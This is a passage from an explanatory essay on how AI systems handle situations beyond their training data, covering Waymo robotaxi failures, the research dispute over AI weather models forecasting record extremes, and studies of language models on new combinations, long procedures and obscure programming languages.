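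The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release, so those miles provided no evidence about the new behaviour.

Waymo updated the cars in November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January that had a different cause. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five cars driven by people.

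Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. That may be true, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked, since most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the fix. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is weaker evidence than a record of no violations would be, because police can issue a citation only after someone records a violation.

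### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. So many did this at once that the requests backed up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and later gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross with less delay.

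This can happen even if every car can handle the scene it meets. Suppose the assistants can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 20, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes. Tests that send one car at a time through a dark intersection cannot reveal this problem. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing the cars that had blocked one another may also require moving some before others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

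### Floods, roadworks and a child near a school

In spring 2026, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded, impassable road during severe weather in San Antonio, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down instead of stopping when it detects a lane that could be too flooded to cross. NHTSA describes Waymo's interim response as changing the maps and restricting driving in bad weather, which reduces how often the cars encounter floods but doesn't improve how they handle them.

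Waymo cars also entered freeway construction zones, near Phoenix in April and in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

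In some of these cases the software failed to recognise something, but in others it detected the bus or the water and then chose the wrong action. The filings do not identify which parts of the software were neural networks, so they are evidence about how complete driving systems fail in unusual conditions, but not direct evidence about gradient-based learning.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison covers only the reaction once the child appeared, and NHTSA is also investigating whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given that it was passing an elementary school at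 drop-off time.

### Low crash rates and strange failures

Many human crashes happen in ordinary traffic because the driver is drunk, tired or distracted. A car that watches in every direction and never gets tired can prevent many of these without being better than a person at handling floods or hand signals. Most of the failures above caused no crash, so they do not appear in the crash rate.

Even failures that cause crashes may have little effect on the average crash rate, just as errors on rare cases have little effect on a test score. Suppose Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles holds in ordinary conditions but rises to 377, a hundred times the human average, in some unusual condition. If one mile in 100,000 is driven in that condition, the overall rate rises by only about 0.004, to 0.674, which is too small a change to detect in the published figures.

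Sharing software also makes the cars' mistakes less independent. A single release gave thousands of cars the same fault with school buses, whereas one driver's tiredness does not make other drivers tired. A power cut or an earthquake can also put much of the fleet into the same unusual condition on the same day. If one mile in 100 were of the unusual kind in the example, the rate would be about 4.4, higher than the human average of 3.77. Human drivers would probably crash more often in a disaster too, but a low rate on normal days is little evidence of whether the cars would do better than people. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an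 earthquake.

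## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test than driving because the training data are public. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, usually using data from 1979 onward. ERA5 is a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines past observations with a physics-based model. Researchers can look up the hottest day or the strongest storm in those data and check whether a later one exceeded it.

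Researchers can also compare AI models with physics-based ones, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Those equations stay the same when the temperature passes a historical record. The usual standard comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and an ensemble, IFS-ENS, of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

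An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later, often six. Repeating a six-hour prediction 20 times, with each output used as the next input, gives a five-day forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Current models rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years. The paper's explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, and the networks learn how these motions affect larger scales without the rapidly growing errors they cause in physics-based simulations. The paper still lists gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record, among the models' known failures.

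### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially, by deleting strong tropical cyclones from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above on the five-step scale of cyclone strength, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers made five training sets from the data for 1979–2015:

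| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random but sparing the strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

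They trained five networks, with different random starting weights, on each of the five training sets, and tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. The networks trained on the full or the random training set predicted this about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days, so anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

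Results for the other storms were similar. If a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening that slowed sharply near that value. If it began a day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

The networks trained on the random set did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the smaller amount of training data does not explain the failure. The failure also did not show up in average scores. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the paths of strong storms about as well as the networks trained on the full set.

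The networks' training data also included pressures below 988 hPa, because it still contained storms from outside the tropics, which often reach them. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind speed follows pressure much less closely outside the tropics. Training on such low pressures did not help the networks when pressure was related differently to the other variables.

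Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without those from the Western Pacific, or without those from the North Atlantic, predicted strengthening for every test storm in the missing region, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the full networks. The networks could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, because their inputs include information about location.

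Even in the full networks' forecasts, the winds within about 200 km of a storm's centre did not balance the pressure differences as they do in ERA5. These networks still forecast the storms fairly well, so the missing balance cannot by itself explain why the other networks failed.

The experiment covers one model and one type of event, although Sun and colleagues expect similar results for others. The test storms were also much stronger than any in the training data without strong cyclones, where pressure went no lower than 988 hPa. Pressure in the test storms fell below 970 hPa, so a model trained on Category 4 storms might do better on Category 5.

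### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km-wide square around Dubai. The highest such total there in AI models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined three models' forecasts of the event. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. The third, FuXi, got the time and place about right but predicted less than 33 mm.

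GraphCast and AIFS could have extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai, or they could have learned from equally heavy rain elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with as much rain or more. In Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity were each within the range of the training data, but together they carried more moisture northward than ever before there, though this combination had occurred elsewhere in the hemisphere.

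The researchers used backpropagation to trace which parts of the input map affected the rainfall prediction, and they fine-tuned models on altered data. The results pointed to translocation, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have taken too much computing power. FuXi's forecast also shows that training on examples from elsewhere does not guarantee success. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the event accurately too.

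### Record heat, cold and wind

To test AI models on unprecedented weather more broadly than a few storms allow, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every local record in 2018 and 2020 for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can produce records in many neighbouring cells.

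They compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather. Over all land data for 2020, the AI models predicted wind speed better than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a model forecasts), and GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time.

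The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if a soft cap kept their predictions near the most extreme training values. They expected probabilistic AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes, to have similar trouble because they learn from the same data.

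### Why even an ideal forecast falls short on records

Several papers from June to October 2026 dispute this interpretation. One objection is that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so its forecasts will look too mild whenever someone checks them only against outcomes that turned out to be extreme.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature differs from the average by s + n, where s is predictable today and n is not. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is s, since n averages zero. This forecast is unbiased, meaning that on days when it is 4, the outcomes average 4.

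On days when the outcome was 4, each part contributed 2 on average because the two parts have the same distribution, so the ideal forecast averaged 2. On days when the outcome was 6, it averaged 3. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, even though nothing caps the forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Beyond the record* and conclude that growing underprediction is not by itself evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

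Checking only observed extremes also rewards forecasters who exaggerate. On days when the outcome is 4, a forecaster who doubles every ideal forecast from s to 2s will average 4, with a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4.5 for the ideal forecast. But doubling raises the error over all days from 1 to 2. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and ran a second comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES did better in those cases too.

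The selection effect also can't fully explain why HRES beat the AI models. HRES simulates one possible future, so in the example an ideal version of it would forecast s plus its own random noise. That noise is unrelated to n, so the forecast also averages 2 when the outcome is 4, and its mean squared error is higher, at 5.5. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as more information about the outcome or a tendency to forecast extremes too often.

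### Different references, different winners

The choice of reference data may have given HRES such an advantage. No dataset contains the exact temperature at every point on Earth, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction. One is ERA5, which the AI models were trained on. Another is HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, which comes from the same system as HRES. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0.

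Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For heat records two days ahead, the typical errors (root mean squared, in °C) were:

| Model | ERA5 as reference | HRES-fc0 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.85 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.90 |

Each kind of model outperforms the other when checked against the reference closest to it. When each is checked against its own reference, HRES leads GraphCast by 1.16 to 1.42. The reversal persisted in cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a heat record, so it is not an effect of selecting observed extremes. The two references also differ in which records they contain. In this sample, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, with only 2,548 in common.

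The original result holds up better for wind. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records with either reference, but not in every comparison based on what the models had forecast.

### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how the ranking depends on the score. The second author, Zhongwei Zhang, had led the study of records. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in 2022. Their error rates for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, imply these numbers for every 1,000 records that occurred:

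| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES catches about twice as many records as Aurora but raises almost nine times as many false alarms. By these numbers, HRES is the better choice if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and Aurora is better below that ratio. HRES generally came first on a score computed only on observed records, which ignores false alarms. The AI models did better at longer lead times on a score that can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses.

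Biegert and colleagues also measured how much information the forecasts contained separately from how well calibrated they were. A thermometer that always shows half the true temperature is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows this can double the reading to get the right value. The models' forecasts of extremes contained about the same amount of information, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and most of the differences in score came from calibration.

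*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), an earlier reply, went further. It recalibrated every model in the same way, turning each forecast into probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, including records, in most settings. But the method fits the probabilities to the same year that it scores, so it measures the forecasts' potential value, not what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

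### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble makes recalibration unnecessary, because the share of its forecasts that break a record already serves as a probability. If that probability is p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² when the record falls and p² when it does not, and lower is better. A related score also covers the size of the record, by adding up the same squared error for every value z above the old one:

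∫ (P(z) − o(z))² dz, from the old record upwards

Here P(z) is the forecast probability of exceeding z, and o(z) is 1 if the real value exceeded z and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all cases, this score penalises both misses and false alarms, and a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by exaggerating.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used it to compare four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS over land in 2022. The four were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. Records came from ERA5 for 1979–2021. The researchers then raised the threshold further, in units of the standard deviation of each month's local extreme from year to year. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles' scores were lower, and so better, than those of IFS-ENS by these amounts:

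| Type of record | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18.0–34.4% | 55.1–61.7% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 1.9–10.1% | 26.0–45.8% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 33.7–40.6% | 20.0–41.5% |

In two-day wind forecasts, three of the ensembles beat IFS-ENS by 16% to 19% at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat IFS-ENS.

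The AI models' large gains over IFS-ENS at the most extreme heat threshold are weak evidence of skill on extreme heat. Only 28 of about 4.8 million combinations of grid cell and time exceeded that threshold, and several may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2 did 17.9% worse than IFS-ENS on an ordinary score for the whole forecast, and GenCast-mini did 20.3% worse. The gains came largely from cases that did not exceed the threshold, because IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

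Suppose, for example, that one case in 1,000 is a record. One system gives the record a probability of 10% and every other case 5%, for a total Brier score of 0.81 + 999 × 0.0025, or about 3.3. Another gives the record 5% and every other case 1%, for a total of about 1.0. The second system scores much better, even though it gave the record only half the probability. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a system can predict heat beyond the historical record.

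Cold records provide better evidence that AI weather models can forecast events beyond the historical record. On the 203 cases more than two standard deviations beyond the old cold record, WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.379, compared with 0.737 for IFS-ENS.

The reference data also affected these results. When scored against HRES-fc0, the three ensembles that start from ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the old heat record, and mostly did better only at more extreme thresholds. The thresholds always came from ERA5, which may disadvantage IFS-ENS because its typical temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's.

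*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for AI. The study used HRES-fc0 as the reference and started every model from ECMWF's analysis. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than IFS-ENS, and a version of GenCast had a 21% better score. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS-ENS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The advantage held when the forecasts were checked against weather station measurements.

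Part of the AI models' advantage over IFS-ENS came from errors in IFS-ENS that are easy to correct. After a standard statistical adjustment, its Brier score for records improved by 14%, and the share of records hotter than every ensemble member's forecast fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

The two October papers on ensembles also differ on how IFS-ENS, the physics-based model, errs. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, which occurred about 1.5 times as often as it predicted. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many, but they used a higher threshold and compared the forecasts with ERA5. Neither result therefore establishes a fixed property of the model.

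AI weather models still struggle to forecast the intensity of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But its peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, while those of IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Good position forecasts are weak evidence that a model can forecast extremes, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. The AI models' storms were too weak, but their winds did strengthen realistically as pressure fell.

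### Local records and states unseen anywhere

In July 2022, the temperature in the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time. Many other places had been that hot, so a model trained on global data had plenty of examples of such heat, but none over Britain. The Dubai study calls an event like this a regional gray swan if similar weather caused the earlier examples. A global gray swan is more intense than any similar event in the training data, anywhere in the world.

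The benchmarks of heat, cold and wind records define a record separately for each grid cell and do not check whether similar weather had occurred elsewhere, so a model could do well on them through translocation alone. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an atmospheric state can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. As with the image classifiers discussed earlier, whether a single variable goes outside its previous range is a poor measure of how far a case is from the training examples.

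Of these experiments, only the one that removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data clearly tested events without similar examples anywhere. The selection effect does not explain its result, since all the networks were tested on the same 20 storms and only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed so badly. The result also does not contradict how well probabilistic models did on local heat records, because those models may have learned from similar heat in other places.

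A probabilistic model might still do better on a global gray swan than FourCastNet did, by giving some probability to storms stronger than any in its training data. Testing this would require training one without strong cyclones, and the October papers on probabilistic models evaluated only models trained with them. Adding simulated storms to the training data could help forecasters in practice, but those storms would then no longer be new to the model.

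## How do language models perform on unfamiliar tasks?

Companies rarely publish the text they train commercial language models on, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test question that looks new appeared in training, either word for word or as a close copy. Researchers call this overlap between test and training data contamination.

One way to detect whether a model has memorised test questions is to write new ones of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 study that compared GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, with a newly written equivalent. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The paper also cites a finding that reordering the answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, can lower accuracy by up to 13%.

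Contamination is only one possible cause of such drops. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many cases where small changes in wording hurt accuracy, including tests of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A drop after rewording means the original score overstated the model's ability. If accuracy doesn't drop, the task still may not be new, since the model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. To be sure a task is new, researchers have to train a model on data they control or build tasks that nobody has published. Otherwise they can only infer that it is new, for instance from how rare the task is on the web.

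### New combinations and longer inputs

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on SCAN, a collection of about 21,000 simple commands and the actions they describe. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the others right. They then removed from the training set every command that combined "jump" with other words, leaving only "jump" by itself. The networks still saw "walk twice" and "look twice", but even the best got only about 1% of the "jump" combinations right. When "turn left" was restricted in the same way, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action for turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left".

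Longer sequences were difficult too. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network was right on about 21% of commands that needed 24 to 48.

Later work showed that the failure on new combinations depends on the training. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the model had to work out each meaning from a few examples. It made errors on fewer than 1% of the new word combinations in SCAN, but still failed completely on the longer sequences.

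In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) solved the length problem by prompting a pretrained model to split each command into shorter ones and then translate these in order, using the earlier results each time. With 14 examples in the prompt, accuracy on the long commands was above 99%, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference. The model may have seen SCAN in training, since the dataset had been public for years, but that should have helped with both prompts.

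Networks can also fail on longer inputs because of how they represent position. A transformer typically adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the sequence. If the numbers in training have at most 20 digits, the lists for later places never get a useful update. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead marked each digit's place within its own number, starting the count at a random value so that training also reached the higher places. With some further changes to the architecture, models trained on additions of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions. As with the shortest-route networks described earlier, the designers supplied part of the structure of the answer.

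### Does a chain of thought carry over to new problems?

Writing out intermediate steps could turn a new problem into a series of familiar ones. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this with small language models trained from scratch. The models learned to write out each step as they transformed short strings of letters, either by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet (FROG becomes SEBT) or by rotating the order of the letters (FROG becomes GFRO). They were almost perfect on the kinds of combinations they had trained on, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on new ones. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

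A small amount of fine-tuning on the new cases fixed most failures, which the researchers took as further evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The experiment shows that writing out steps is not enough by itself to prevent these failures. It is weaker evidence about large models, which are trained on millions of different kinds of problem instead of a handful.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, derived conditions under which a chain of thought does carry over. Suppose that a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen English paired with German. It can still translate English into German by going through French. For a chain of T steps, they proved that

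error on the whole task ≤ C × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

Here "error" means expected loss, and C depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow with T. For example, if each of 20 steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one goes wrong can be close to 20%. The researchers also constructed a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so no general proof can avoid this growth.

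The bound requires that training covers each step as it will occur in the new task, and that the text so far contains all the information required for the next step. Each step that occurs in different circumstances from those in training adds a term for the mismatch, similar to the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This may explain why the letter-string models failed even on combinations of known operations, since a familiar step can look unfamiliar to a small model when it follows a different one. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, models trained on short chains did generalise to longer ones, and writing down the current state explicitly was crucial.

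Even a model that has learned the right steps may not use them. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used RLVR to train a 7-billion-weight model to run functions backwards. The prompt gives a function's code and an output, and the model has to find several inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces every digit with the last digit of its double, and the output is 64. The 6 must come from a 3 or an 8, and the 4 from a 2 or a 7, so 32 and 87 are two of the solutions. The researchers call this method derivation. The model can also guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. This is feasible for two digits, but there are ten billion strings of ten digits.

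The trained model solved about 90% of problems of the usual size, including ones with functions it had not trained on, and used derivation in 85% of them. On three of four harder test sets, it used derivation less than 50% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 80% when problems only required more solutions, but fell to 6% for functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. In most failures, the model went through possible digits until it ran out of space.

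Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have only a single solution. This nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder tests and raised accuracy considerably, although the added problems resembled those tests less than the original ones did. Choosing training problems that make a good strategy more reliable can therefore improve performance on new cases, even if the training data doesn't become more like them. The evidence comes mainly from one fairly small model and one family of puzzles, and another language model classified the strategy used in each answer.

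### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested much larger models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

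On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds always failed. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models have not developed general problem-solving skills.

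In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the tests partly measured something else. He argued that a full list of moves for a large tower doesn't fit into a model's answer. He also pointed out that in a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the researchers had counted models as failing cases that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen later described his paper as a joke, and it contains mistakes, but he was right that these cases are unsolvable.

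The objection about length is only partly right. At about 10 tokens per move, 15 discs take around 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000, but the models already failed at 10 discs, which take only about 10,000. A better explanation for the sudden drop may be the scoring, which counts a single wrong move as a complete failure. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per move would solve 5 discs in 73% of attempts, 8 discs in 8% and 10 discs almost never. Scoring does not explain the shorter chains of thought.

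In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests from the Apple paper. When the river puzzles were limited to ones with a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. The Apple paper's river result was therefore mostly an artefact of including unsolvable puzzles, but the models' difficulty with carrying out long procedures was real.

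Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 discs. Many textbooks include such programs, so this may only show that the models had memorized one. Programming languages with few textbooks make it easier to test whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem by writing code.

### Obscure programming languages

EsoLang-Bench contains 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or finding the longest increasing subsequence. Models have to solve them in five deliberately strange programming languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their values. Programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in Shakespeare read like a play.

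To estimate how rare the languages are in training data, Sharma and Chopra counted the public code repositories tagged with each name on GitHub and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Companies also have little commercial reason to train models on languages like Brainfuck and Shakespeare. These languages are therefore rare in training data but not necessarily absent, and 2,028 repositories could contain a lot of Brainfuck.

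The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the obscure languages, with the manual in the prompt, five leading models solved between 0% and 11%, depending on the model, the language and the method. They solved only problems from the easiest of the four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Most attempts in Whitespace and Unlambda were not valid programs, while those in Brainfuck were usually valid but often did the wrong thing.

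The Python scores show that the problems themselves are easy for the models, but it's unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity, because Brainfuck would be difficult even for someone who had seen a lot of it. *EsoLang-Bench* drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier abstract, that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not lead to genuine learning.

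That conclusion did not hold under better test conditions. The first coding agents, which could run their programs in an interpreter, scored at most 13.8% on Brainfuck, according to the EsoLang-Bench website. Then Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six agents work through all the problems for a language in one long session. The agents could save files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. On the other four languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved an average of 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

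GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck show how much depended on the conditions:

| Conditions | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One answer, with the manual in the prompt | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with the interpreter's output after each | 5 |
| Long session with tools, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Long session with tools, free choice of method | 79 |

The model's weights did not change during these tests, so the improvement came from what the model could do and record while working. In the last condition, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing Brainfuck themselves and instead wrote Python programs that generated it, which let them name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. On one problem, Opus 4.6 failed with a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python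 for GPT-5.4.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass this method on to weaker agents. A written description hardly helped. A small Python library for building generators, without any solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini. These two agents had lacked a working implementation more than the idea. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

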